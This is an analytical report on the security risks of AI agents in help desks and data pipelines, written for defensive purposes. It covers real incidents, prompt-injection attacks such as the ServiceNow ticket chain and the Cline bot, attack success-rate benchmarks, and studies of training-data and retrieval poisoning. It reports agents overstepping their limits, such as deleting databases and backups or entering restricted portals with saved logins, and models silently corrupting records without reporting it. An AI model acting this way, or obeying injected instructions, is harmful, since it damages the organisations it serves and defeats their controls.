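Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports the founder's claim that the same command wiped the backups and led to a 30-hour outage. Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, which gives Railway's account, states that the backups only appeared to be unavailable and that Railway has since recovered all the data. Railway accepts that the token had "more access than the work required" and that its process for creating tokens did not make clear which level of access to choose. Deletions through that route used to take effect immediately, but Railway now holds them for 48 hours so customers can cancel them.

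This case suggests that an organisation should count every credential an agent can find as part of the agent's permissions. The PocketOS agent's effective access included every credential it could find on the machine, whoever had put it there and for whatever purpose. A saved login also extends an agent's access. Wang and colleagues cite an OpenAI agent that got into Australian government health portals, including one for Medicare statistics. Australia began investigating in September 2026. When the researchers recreated the incident, agents used the browser's saved sign-in to enter the restricted area in 14 of 15 runs, and in none of the 30 control runs.

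An agent that cannot change anything itself can still contribute to an outage if a person acts on its advice. In March 2026 Amazon's retail business called engineers to a meeting about a series of outages. Ars Technica (2026) reports that the briefing note mentioned a "high blast radius" and "Gen-AI assisted changes". According to the Financial Times, someone removed the reference to AI before the meeting. On 12 March, Fortune (2026) reported Amazon's reply that only one incident involved AI tools, and that an engineer in that incident had followed inaccurate advice that an agent drew from an out-of-date internal wiki. Six days later, another Fortune article (2026) quoted Amazon as saying that the cause was "unrelated to AI" and that its systems had let an engineering team's error spread too far.

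These statements are hard to reconcile unless Amazon considers the engineer responsible for an AI tool's bad advice. Either way, this kind of failure depends on the engineer's permissions rather than the agent's, so a read-only assistant that administrators consult is somewhat riskier than its account settings suggest.

Some reports prove unreliable when checked. In autumn 2026 a Swedish newspaper's sources said that an AI agent had erased the finished edit of a television series. Digital Trends' *A TV show’s entire season was reportedly erased by an AI agent* adds that the broadcaster blamed human factors and a failed backup but did not fully rule out AI. Wang and colleagues count this claim as one of two reports that conflict with their sources. They also corrected 76 of their 253 records, usually changing a number, a date or the name of a model.

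Two larger studies of incidents give some idea of the damage to expect. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026) analysed failures of coding agents and found that 75.1% degraded a system, 31.1% lost data and 18.5% involved a security breach, with some counted more than once. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 207 accidents and attacks involving files. Agents wrongly wrote to files in 44% of them, deleted files in 39% and leaked secrets in 17%. In 40% of the reports where the outcome was known, the owner could not fully recover the data. Overwriting may be a worse problem than deletion for a records office, because the file is still there and looks normal until someone opens it.

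Nearly all of these cases come from software development, where agents have had wide permissions the longest. They show that agents can and do cause damage using valid credentials. It is much less clear how often this happens in a water company's help desk or a military supply office.

### Why volume matters

An agent with a very low error rate can still cause regular accidents if it does enough work. Suppose a help-desk agent handles 10,000 tickets a day and makes a destructive error, such as deleting the wrong account, on one in every 100,000. It would avoid such errors 99.999% of the time but still make one every ten days on average, or about 36 a year.

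If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one is about 63% in any ten days and about 95% in thirty. A trial of 1,000 tickets has only a 1% chance of including a destructive error, so a manager could see a perfect result and still have an accident within two weeks.

Human technicians with the same error rate would cause as many accidents, so the volume of tickets alone is not a reason to prefer them to the agent. But people tend to make different mistakes at different times. If someone introduces a fault while changing the agent's instructions, an agent handling 10,000 tickets a day may repeat the same mistake on every similar ticket until somebody notices.

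The expected damage is the number of tickets multiplied by the error rate and by the average damage per error. Better models may reduce the error rate, but an organisation has little control over that rate and cannot easily measure it. It has more control over the damage per error, because it decides which accounts the agent can delete and whether anyone can restore them. An agent that can only read and summarise tickets could not delete anything, even if it made the same misjudgement once in every 100,000 tickets.

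## Ticket-handling agents and instructions hidden in tickets

A help-desk agent has to read whatever people write in tickets. If it can also change accounts or records, anyone who can file a ticket can try to direct those changes through prompt injection.

### Why models confuse text with instructions

A language model processes its whole input, including the standing instructions and the ticket, as a sequence of tokens, which are words or parts of words. It repeatedly predicts a likely next token and adds it to the sequence. Nothing in this process separates commands from the text the model is meant to work on. Developers train models to prioritise the standing instructions, which works most of the time, but an attacker may still find wording that makes a harmful tool call the most likely continuation.

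Older software had a similar problem, called SQL injection, and programmers found a reliable fix. Many websites keep their records in databases that take commands in a language called SQL. If a site asks for a surname and pastes the answer into a command, a visitor who types a piece of SQL instead can change what the command does, and may be able to copy or alter the whole database. Programmers prevent this with parameterised queries, in which the program sends the command and the surname separately, so the database never treats the surname as part of the command.

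No one has found an equivalent of the SQL injection fix for language models. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre on 8 December 2025, David C, one of the centre's technical directors, warns that prompt injection "may never be totally mitigated" in the way that SQL injection can be. He lists three approaches researchers are trying: detecting attacks, training models to put instructions ahead of data, and marking which parts of the input are data. He argues that all three try to add a distinction between instructions and data that the technology does not have. Blocking known attack phrases is weaker still, because an attacker can reword a sentence in endless ways.

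He therefore calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy". Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but he thinks organisations can only make attacks on a model rarer and less damaging. A language model may be a poor choice for a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk. OpenAI also conceded that month that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*.

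David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides an instruction in a CV, which has no good reason to contain instructions to the software that reads it. Tickets are harder to handle because they normally contain requests, such as to unlock an account. The help desk has to decide whether the requester is allowed to ask for that action, and it cannot tell from the ticket's wording.

### A ticket that borrowed an administrator's rights

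In November 2025 AppOmni, which sells security tools for cloud software, showed how such an attack could work on ServiceNow, a platform that many organisations use for IT tickets. Aaron Costello, then AppOmni's head of security research, tested ServiceNow's Now Assist agents with the product's own protection against prompt injection switched on.

Costello set up two of ServiceNow's ready-made agents so that only an administrator could use them. One sorted incident tickets, which it could read and summarise. The other managed records and could read, create and update many kinds of them. He also created an ordinary user who could file tickets but could not open anyone else's. The attack had five steps:

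1. The ordinary user filed a ticket. In its description field he put text telling any agent that read it to copy another person's ticket into this one, and to find a more capable agent if necessary.
2. The administrator asked the sorting agent to deal with the new ticket, which is routine work.
3. The sorting agent read the description but could not make the change itself. ServiceNow's coordinating software looked for an agent that could, and found the record-management agent.
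4. The record-management agent opened the protected ticket and copied its contents into the ordinary user's ticket. ServiceNow allowed this because the agents were running with the administrator's rights.
5. The ordinary user opened his own ticket and read the copied text.

In other tests, Costello got the agents to give a malicious user the administrator role. On a system that could send email, he also got them to send data out of the company.

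If an agent acts with the rights of whoever is using it, an ordinary user can't get someone else's ticket just by asking the agent for it. In this case, however, an ordinary user supplied the instruction while an administrator was using the agent, and ServiceNow checked only the administrator's rights.

Three default settings let the agents work together. Both language models available to customers supported agent discovery, the feature that lets one agent find another. ServiceNow also put agents that shared a chat channel into the same team and marked newly published agents as discoverable. An administrator who published two agents to the same channel therefore connected them, possibly without realising it. The attack also required the agents' tools to run without a person approving each action.

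ServiceNow's security staff told Costello that the product was behaving as intended, and they updated its documentation to make this clearer. Their reply is partly reasonable, because the administrator was entitled to open both tickets, and a customer could block this attack by requiring approval for changes or by putting the two agents in separate teams. But ServiceNow's access rules had stopped the ordinary user from reading the protected ticket, and the agents then delivered it to him. If the company intends this, each customer has to find and change the relevant settings.

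AppOmni sells a product that monitors ServiceNow agents, so it has a commercial interest in the problem. It describes a demonstration with no known victim, and does not say how often the attack failed. But ServiceNow confirmed the behaviour, so there is little doubt that the attack route existed.

### BodySnatcher

Costello also found a ServiceNow flaw called BodySnatcher, through which an attacker could again use an AI agent with an administrator's rights. But its cause was a conventional weakness in authentication, the process of checking who someone is, so the attacker did not have to mislead a model.

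ServiceNow lets outside programs, such as workplace chat apps, pass messages to its chatbot. AppOmni found that the connections for AI agents all relied on one secret key, the same for every customer. These connections also matched each message to a ServiceNow account by email address alone. A stranger who had the key and knew an administrator's email address could therefore send messages as that administrator, without a password or a second proof of identity.

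Without the AI agents, this would have been a fairly small problem. An attacker could have posed as a colleague and written to a human in IT support, but the replies would have gone elsewhere. Through the same connection, however, Costello could also run an agent able to create records in any table, including the lists of users and their roles. In his demonstration, the agent created an account and made it an administrator, and he could then log in to it.

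SC Media reports that the flaw scored 9.3 out of 10 on CVSS, a standard severity scale. AppOmni reported it to ServiceNow on 23 October 2025, and ServiceNow issued a fix on 30 October. Customers who ran their own copies had to install the update themselves. ServiceNow also removed the agent, which had the same name as the record-management agent in the ticket experiment.

SC Media, citing TechRadar, reported that nobody had yet observed an attack through BodySnatcher, and GCVE's vulnerability record lists exploitation as "none". This is reassuring, but an intruder posing as a real administrator might be hard to spot in the logs. The record also classifies the flaw as "Execution with Unnecessary Privileges", a description that fits the agent at least as well as it fits the login check.

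ServiceNow could fix the BodySnatcher vulnerability in a week because the flaw was a faulty identity check, but no similar fix would guarantee that a model ignores instructions hidden in a ticket.

### The Cline release

In the Cline case, an intruder published software without permission, probably after gaining access through a bot that handled tickets. Cline makes an open-source AI coding tool and develops it on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. On 21 December 2025 the company set up Anthropic's Claude to analyse and answer each new "issue", GitHub's term for a bug report or request. Anyone with a GitHub account could file one.

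*Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026) explains that Cline's bot had few permissions on GitHub. It could read the code and write to issues, but not change the code. It could also run commands on the temporary machine where it worked. That machine shared a cache, a store of files kept for reuse, with the program that published Cline's nightly test versions. An attacker who controlled the bot could plant files in the cache and wait for the nightly program to use them. The attacker's code would then run where the keys for publishing software were available, although a list of the bot's permissions would not have included those keys.

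The security researcher Adnan Khan discovered this route. His paper *Clinejection* describes how he tested the first step in a copy of the project, using his own key for Claude. The model ran his command in every attempt. He worked out the later steps from Cline's public configuration and his earlier research on caches. He also noticed that the keys for nightly releases could publish ordinary ones, including updates to Cline's editor extension, which had passed 5 million installs.

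Khan reported the weakness on 1 January 2026 and tried several more times to reach the company. He got no useful answer, so he published his findings on 9 February. Cline removed the bot within 30 minutes. It also began replacing its publishing keys, but deleted the wrong one and left an exposed key active. The next day, an anonymous person emailed Khan claiming to hold working keys. Khan passed this on, and Cline told him on 11 February that it had replaced all the keys.

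At 3:26 a.m. Pacific time on 17 February, an unknown person used the remaining key to publish a new version of Cline's command-line tool. The only addition was an instruction to install the open-source agent OpenClaw. Cline published a clean version about eight hours later. The company found no sign that anyone had taken user data or tampered with the editor extension. The Hacker News (2026) quotes Henrik Plate of the security firm Endor Labs as saying the overall impact was low, partly because OpenClaw is not malicious.

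The intruder's use of the bot is less certain than the rest of the account. Khan found signs that someone had tampered with Cline's cache between 31 January and 3 February, before he published. He considered the bot the most obvious entry point but could not confirm it. An independent investigation, *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, concludes that the attacker found Khan's test material early and used it against the bot. The AI Incident Database qualifies this account with the word "reportedly".

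Prompt injection would also have done less harm if Cline had answered the January report or deleted the right key. But a bot that did clerical work and had read-only access to the code still gave anyone who could write a convincing issue title a way to get the company's release keys.

### How often the attacks work

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition run by the security firm Gray Swan with several AI companies and the British and American governments' AI institutes. In an indirect injection, the attacker hides the instruction in something the agent reads, such as an email or file, instead of typing it to the agent as a user. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. To succeed, they generally had to get the model to take a specified harmful action and give a final reply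 that concealed it.

Attacks succeeded 8,648 times, or in about 3.2% of attempts. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Attacks worked 4.8% of the time on agents that used tools for tasks such as shopping or healthcare, and 2.5% of the time on coding agents. A help-desk agent is more like the shopping and healthcare agents.

Participants could see the conversation leading up to the attack and knew exactly which action to aim for. Real attackers usually know less, so Dziemian and colleagues treat their rates as an upper bound for attacks that get only one turn. For a help desk, though, the rates look too low because they count only attacks in which the agent also hid the action in its reply. A truthful reply may come too late if the agent has already given a stranger control of an account. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 took the harmful action in 1% to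 3% of attempts, including those in which their replies revealed it.

A rate per attempt also says little until we know how many attempts the attacker gets. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is:

1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. If each has a 0.2% chance, that figure falls to about 18%, and the attacker needs nearly 350 attempts for an even chance.

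In real tests, repeated attempts succeed less often than they would if each attempt were independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that especially strong attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. Independent attempts with the same starting rate would have reached about 38% after ten and more than 99% after 100. The likely reason is that some situations are much harder to attack than others. Suppose 2% of attempts succeed against half of a company's agents and none succeed against the other half. The average is still 1% per attempt, but after 100 attempts on each agent, the attacker would have succeeded against about 43% of them, compared with 63% if every agent had the same 1% rate. The formula therefore shows why repeated attempts help an attacker, but a company needs tests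 with many attempts to learn how much they help.

AI companies publish some of these tests in system cards, which describe how they evaluated a model. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5 covers prompt injection, and Schneier (2026) quotes a comparison with other models in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*. VentureBeat has reported the figures for two earlier Claude models, and TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* covers OpenAI's. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* describes a tracker that Gray Swan publishes.

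| Model | Test | Attempts allowed | Attacker's success rate | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan benchmark | 1 | 0.2% | Schneier |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan benchmark | 15 | 2.0% | Schneier |
| Muse Spark | Gray Swan benchmark | 15 | 16.5% | Schneier |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Gray Swan benchmark | 15 | 20.0% | Schneier |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's indirect tests | 1 | 3.77% | TechRepublic |
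| Claude Opus 4.8 | Coding | 1 | 7.03%, or 2.09% with safeguards | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Coding | 200 | 0% | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Controlling a screen | 1 | 17.8% | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Controlling a screen | 200 | 78.6%, or 57.1% with safeguards | VentureBeat |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Gray Swan tracker | 15 | 2.3% | iAfrica |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | Gray Swan tracker | 15 | 94.3% | iAfrica |

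Only rows from the same test are comparable. Claude Opus 4.8 is newer than Opus 4.6 but resisted coding attacks less well, most likely because it faced a stronger attacker. The kind of work also matters. Opus 4.6 resisted every coding attack, but when it controlled a screen, an attack usually succeeded eventually. None of the rows covers help-desk work. TechRepublic notes that OpenAI's percentages count successful attempts in its own test environments, not the probability of a breach in a working system.

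OpenAI reports separate failure rates for direct and indirect attacks, and a reader could easily use the wrong one. The text that Costello hid in a ticket was an indirect attack, so the indirect rate is the relevant one. GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks, in which the user tries to override the instructions that are supposed to take priority. Its failure rate on indirect attacks was about 75 times higher.

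In one of the best new results, reported by The Decoder, attacks on Opus 5 as a browser agent failed in all 129 of Anthropic's test scenarios. However, the test used Anthropic's own software, and a help desk may run the model in someone else's. A test of 129 scenarios could also miss rare vulnerabilities. If 2% of all similar scenarios were vulnerable, a random set of 129 would contain no vulnerable ones about 7% of the time.

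A low attack success rate may also reflect a weak attacker. OpenAI trained a model called GPT-Red to find prompt injections by rewarding it for successful attacks on other models. Help Net Security's *GPT-Red beat human red teamers on a prompt injection test* (2026) reports that it succeeded in 84% of scenarios against GPT-5.1, while human testers succeeded in only a small share of the same scenarios. GPT-Red also attacked a real vending machine run by an AI agent in OpenAI's office. After practising in a simulation, it cut one item's price to 50 cents, listed an expensive new item at the same price and cancelled another customer's order. The harm was minor, but AI purchasing agents also change prices and cancel orders.

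OpenAI now trains its models against GPT-Red's attacks, which helps to explain why direct attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol have a low success rate. OpenAI does not share GPT-Red, but others could presumably build something similar.

The choice of model also matters a great deal, which complicates the advice to keep sensitive systems apart from commercial AI. One way to follow that advice is to run an open-weight model, whose files anyone can download, on the organisation's own computers. In Gray Swan's tracker, open-weight models were generally easier to manipulate than closed ones. Nvidia's Nemotron had the worst result, and Fakti's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives a rate of 64.7% for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. An armed force that moved its help desk to such a model would stop sending tickets to an outside supplier, but instructions hidden in those tickets might be more likely to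 work.

David C recommends that companies log failed tool calls, because an attacker will probably have to refine an attack before it works. The logs would help against someone who experimented on the live help desk, but a more careful attacker would practise elsewhere, as Khan did with his copy of Cline's project. A private help desk is harder to copy than an open-source project, but many companies use the same commercial models and ready-made agents, which an attacker could practise on.

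Dziemian and colleagues' results suggest that an attacker would benefit from testing attacks before filing a ticket. When the researchers repeated attacks that had already worked on the Claude and GPT models, at least half worked again on the same model. The attacks that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5 also worked 44% to 81% of the time on the competition's other models. An attacker could therefore make hundreds of attempts in private and then file only one or two tickets, so a limit on tickets per user would not stop them.

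## Automated data pipelines and corrupted records

An AI system can do damage without taking any harmful action if people and other programs rely on records it got wrong. This is the main risk in a data pipeline, a chain of programs that moves records from one place to another and changes their form along the way.

Suppose a water company wants one maintenance database for all its pumps. The information arrives as sensor readings, scanned inspection reports and spreadsheets from a smaller firm it has just bought. An AI pipeline extracts the pump number and condition from each scan, converts dates and measurements to a common format, labels each job as urgent or routine, and merges entries that seem to describe the same pump. A scheduling program then reads the database and books the repair crews. If the model misreads a smudged 3 as an 8, the scheduling program receives the 8 with no sign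 that it is wrong.

An AI tool reportedly mislabelled recruits at US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) in autumn 2025. ICE used it to find recruits who were already law enforcement officers and could take four weeks of online training instead of eight weeks in person. The Independent, citing two unnamed sources who spoke to NBC News, reported that the tool picked every applicant with the word "officer" in their résumé, including other kinds of officer. According to the AI Incident Database, ICE reportedly found the mistake, reviewed the résumés by hand and gave the affected recruits more training. The list of names looked plausible, so anyone using it would have had to open the résumés to see the problem.

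### Why a bad record can outlast an outage

People keep using a wrong record because it is harder to notice than a database outage, which they would spot within minutes. If a pump is wrongly recorded as being in good condition, a planner has no reason to phone the site, and the first sign of trouble may be the pump seizing months later. Even then, the crew may blame a worn bearing and never check the data.

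Meanwhile the error spreads. Someone copies the list into a budget forecast, and another program uses it to order spare parts, so correcting the database does not correct the forecast or the order. Backups also help less than they would after a deletion. If the company keeps backups for 30 days and discovers the error after 60, every backup contains it. Staff then have to work out which records they can trust and which decisions they need to revisit.

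Plausible errors last longer than obvious ones. An inspection date in the year 2206, for example, will probably crash a report or look wrong to someone reading it.

### Four causes of bad data

An honest conversion error is an unintended mistake in extracting, converting, labelling or merging a record. Drift is a change in the incoming data that makes a model less accurate even though the model is unchanged. In training-data poisoning, someone deliberately corrupts the data a model learns from. An attacker can also corrupt the documents a model looks up, or the memory it keeps from earlier sessions, without changing the model.

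| Cause | Who can cause it | When it takes effect | How people find it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest conversion error | Anyone who builds the pipeline or supplies its data, or the AI model itself | When someone uses the record | Comparing the record with the original or with the equipment |
| Drift | Often nobody in particular, for example after a merger or a change of sensors | Usually gradually, but overnight if a format changes | Tracking accuracy and comparing new data with the training data |
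| Poisoned training data | Anyone whose text or labels a developer collects | After training, perhaps only when a trigger appears | Screening data before training and searching the model for hidden behaviour, both unreliable |
| Poisoned documents or memory | Anyone who can edit a source or get text into the memory | The next time the model retrieves it | Checking which sources an answer used and who changed them |

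Drift can be hard to tell from an attack. *AI Data Security* (2025), which the US National Security Agency wrote with the FBI and American, Australian, British and New Zealand cyber agencies, suggests looking at the speed of the change. Gradual changes are more likely to be drift, and abrupt, dramatic ones an attack.

This is a reasonable first guess, but it can mislead. The guidance itself lists a switch from miles to kilometres as a cause of drift, and that change is abrupt but usually innocent. An attacker could also make gradual changes by altering a few records a week. The unit switch also shows that the categories overlap, because failing to convert the distances is a conversion error that causes drift in the data fed to a model trained on miles.

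### A wrong unit on 30 pumps

Suppose the water company has 1,000 pumps with sensors that measure vibration, which tends to rise as a bearing wears out. The sensors on 970 pumps report in millimetres per second. The other 30 pumps, or 3%, came from the smaller firm, and their sensors report in inches per second. The pipeline labels every reading as millimetres per second. An inch is 25.4 millimetres, so the vibration readings in the database for those 30 pumps are too low by a factor of 25.4.

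The company sends a crew when a reading passes 7 mm/s. One of the 30 pumps has a failing bearing and vibrates at 10 mm/s. Its sensor reports 0.39 inches per second, but the database records this as 0.39 mm/s, which would indicate a pump in excellent condition. To trigger a visit, the pump would have to vibrate at 7 × 25.4 = 178 mm/s, and it would presumably break long before that.

The company also has an alarm that goes off if the average for the whole fleet changes by more than 5%. If the 30 pumps really vibrate about as much as the others, and the true average is v, the database shows:

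0.97v + 0.03v / 25.4 ≈ 0.971v

The average falls by about 3%, so the alarm does not go off. The company could mislabel 52 pumps before the alarm went off. An alarm on each pump would work better, because each affected reading would drop by 96% overnight. But if the label was wrong from the day the company connected the sensors, there is no earlier reading to compare against.

An ordinary script could make this mistake too. An AI model may be more likely to make it without reporting an error, because it can guess a missing unit from the surrounding text, whereas a simple program might stop and report the problem.

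Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) measured how often models make unintentional errors of this general kind in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*. They gave 19 models real documents from 52 professional fields and asked them to make reversible changes and then undo them, such as splitting an accounting ledger by type of expense and merging it again. A perfect model would return the original. After ten round trips, or 20 edits, the best three models (Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4) had lost an average of 25% of the content. The errors were few but severe, and the models did not report them. Giving four of the models basic tools for editing files and running code made the results slightly worse.

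A pipeline normally handles each record only a few times, so the result after one round trip is more relevant. At that point, the same three models had kept between 94% and 97% of the content. They did better on databases and computer code than on ordinary prose, and newer models may do better still. But losing 3% of an equipment register is serious if nobody knows which entries to check.

### Poisoned training data

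Some earlier research assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed share of a model's training text, such as 0.1%. For a large model, the attacker would have to write an enormous amount of text.

In October 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities challenged that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025). They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns). They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. Each poisoned document contained ordinary writing, a trigger phrase and then gibberish.

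The aim was to plant a backdoor, the hidden response to a trigger that makes a model a "sleeper agent". This worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but not with 100. The backdoored models wrote gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of its training text, but the extra clean text did not protect it.

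In the study, 250 documents were enough to make models write gibberish, a simple and fairly harmless behaviour that Souly and colleagues chose because they could measure it without further training. The study does not show that the same number would produce other behaviours or work on every model. The largest model tested had 13 billion parameters, and leading commercial models are much larger. Before release, developers also train models further to make them helpful and safe, and the study did not test whether the backdoor would survive this. In a related experiment, where the trigger made a model switch from English to German, more training on clean text gradually weakened the backdoor.

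The poisoned documents also have to get into the training data. The NSA guidance notes that many datasets are lists of web addresses, some of which have expired. An attacker can often buy enough of them to poison a dataset for roughly $1,000, and in some cases for $60. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated the chances for comments posted under web pages. They simulated the comments so as not to poison real sites. About 3.4% of pages had comment sections, 71.9% of the planted comments survived conversion to plain text, and 5.5% of those passed the filters that developers use to remove poor text:

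0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

About 0.13% of pages would get into the data, so an attacker would have to try roughly 190,000 pages to insert 250 documents. Automated posting makes this feasible, but it would be conspicuous.

Two later experiments tested whether the effects of poisoned training data survive further training, with different results. Graf and colleagues used poisoned text to make models prefer one company to a rival. After further training on clean examples, the smallest model kept about 40% of the effect, but a model about ten times larger kept less than 15%. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) planted a more dangerous behaviour: an agent ran an attacker's command when a trigger appeared. This behaviour survived all later training and was stronger in larger models. With a 4-billion-parameter model, the agent ran the command at least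 once in 32 tries on 92.7% of test requests. The trigger in that test was a kind of file path that users might mention anyway. The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on ordinary tests, so a buyer who checked only performance would have missed the backdoor.

The 92.7% result required poisoning 0.1% of the training text, or about half a million documents. With 2,500 documents and a different trigger, the rate was 1.4%. This suggests that planting a useful action takes much more poisoned text than planting gibberish. It is unclear whether the largest commercial models would behave more like those in Graf's experiment or those in Hu's.

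Hiding a worn pump by poisoning a general-purpose model would be indirect. It would be more direct if the company trained a small model on its own maintenance records, because everyone who writes those records would supply training data. Souly and colleagues also poisoned the later training of an existing model, and the number of poisoned examples still mattered most, even when the clean data rose from 1,000 examples to 100,000. A company therefore cannot assume that its accurate records will outweigh a few falsified ones.

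### Poisoned documents and memory

Many office assistants use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which searches a collection of documents and adds the most relevant passages to the model's input. This lets them answer questions about a company's own procedures. An attacker who can edit one of the documents can influence those answers without changing the model. The edit may be a prompt injection or a false statement, such as a wrong pressure limit, which contains no instruction for a filter to detect. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) notes that such content can affect many queries or sessions because it stays in the collection until someone removes it.

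IT departments are vulnerable to attack through their runbooks, the written procedures for dealing with faults. *TriFleetRCA* (2026), a study of an AI assistant that diagnoses software failures, describes an attacker who edits the wiki where the assistant gets its runbooks. The assistant cannot run commands itself, but it may then recommend a destructive one to an engineer at three in the morning, and the engineer can run it.

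The master's thesis *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge Bases* (He, 2026) tested a similar attack on a knowledge base of British government building guidance. It used 150 questions with definite answers, such as the width of an escape stair, and planted five false passages for each. The attack succeeded on 33 of the 150 questions (22%), counting only answers that gave the attacker's value and left out the correct one. *TRIS* (2026) cites an earlier study in which five poisoned texts per question succeeded more than 90% of the time. The thesis's stricter scoring or the different system may explain the gap, so neither figure is a general success rate.

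The assistant's tone did not reliably show whether its answers were correct. Poisoning reduced its accuracy by 21.6 percentage points, but the share of strongly assertive answers fell by only 4.3 points. The researcher also planted notices of fake official amendments, and the assistant repeated them in all 18 answers in that test, often alongside the correct value.

An agent's memory has a similar weakness. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and Minnich, 2026) tested five memory systems on 155 long tasks spread over several sessions. An agent could save a malicious instruction in one session and act on it in a later one, and all five systems were susceptible to some degree. *MemPoison* (2026) reports that increasing the memory from 50 records to 500 reduced corruption, but corruption still affected about 39% to 44% of cases in the main tests. A different method of searching the memory reduced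 this to about 21%.

These experiments measure what a model writes, and most physical harm would require someone to act on it. The critical-infrastructure survey *SoK*, by researchers at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, describes a hypothetical scenario in which this happens at an electricity grid.

A transmission company buys an AI assistant that helps with faults and maintenance planning by searching engineering manuals, incident tickets, notes on the grid's layout, suppliers' advisories and internal procedures. An attacker tampers with one of these sources. As a result, during an incident, the assistant recommends a switching action that is unsafe but looks consistent with normal procedure. The operator is short of time and tired of alerts, and may accept it. Accepting it could change protection settings or send engineers after the wrong fault, which puts more stress on neighbouring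 systems. Other tools may then reuse the same false information and delay the recovery.

The results reported by He make it plausible that an altered manual could lead the assistant to give a confident wrong answer. It is less certain that the operator would act on it. An operator who can see the state of the grid on a separate display has a chance to notice that the advice does not fit, but one who relies on the assistant to summarise that display has much less of a chance. An out-of-date manual could lead to the same recommendation without an attacker.

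### Checks for a pipeline

The NSA guidance is mainly about data for training and running AI models, but much of its advice suits any pipeline. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) recommended it to infrastructure operators and defence companies in *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025). The guidance covers in detail how to record where data came from and keep the originals. Its advice on data-quality tests and cross-checking is general, so each organisation has to work out the limits and comparisons for its own records.

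For the pumps, a unit test would reject any reading that arrived without a unit from the sensor itself. A range test would flag readings that a working pump should never produce, but it would need a lower limit as well as an upper one. A healthy pump vibrating at 2 mm/s would appear in the database as 0.08, which a lower limit of 0.2 would catch, but the failing pump, at 0.39, would pass. A limit of 0.5 would catch both but also flag pumps that are switched off. Even with the 0.2 limit, an engineer who checked where the flagged readings came from could find the failing pump.

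She can do that only if the pipeline records the origin of each reading. The guidance recommends a log that traces data to its source and records every later change, and that nobody can secretly rewrite. With such a log, she can start from one suspicious pump and find the other 29 from the same firm. The guidance also recommends hashes, which are short codes calculated from a file that change if anyone alters it. A hash can reveal tampering, but it cannot show that the original file was correct. If the pipeline adds the wrong unit before it calculates the hash, the wrong record will pass every later hash check.

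Software that summarises or combines records also has to keep track of where the information came from. In He's experiment, a filter that admitted only registered documents did not measurably reduce accuracy in the main set-up. However, the system also wrote its own descriptions of items in the documents and did not record the source of each description. A later test left a genuine amendment off the register. The filter blocked its text, but in 14 of 16 cases the amendment's wording still reached the model through those descriptions, and poisoned text could get through the same way. Another defence, which checked answers against the passages they cited, stopped attacks mainly by refusing to answer 69% to 80% of the poisoned questions. It also reduced accuracy on clean documents by up to 74 percentage points.

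Original records matter most when a conversion loses information. The company could repair the pump readings by multiplying them by 25.4, once it knew which ones were wrong, but no formula can recover a digit that a model misread from a scan. The guidance advises organisations to sign original data digitally and save each lasting change as a new entry. If the company does this, it can correct the pipeline and run it again on the original records.

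Reconciliation compares the database with an independent source, so a planner's spreadsheet copied from the database is no use. To check the vibration records, a technician could take readings from some pumps with a hand-held meter. A random sample of 50 pumps has about a 79% chance of including at least one of the 30 bad ones, and a sample of 100 has about a 96% chance. If only three pumps were wrong, a sample of 100 would have about a 27% chance of including one. Random checks are therefore likely to find a faulty batch but can easily miss a few altered records, so the company should also check the pumps whose failure would do the most harm.

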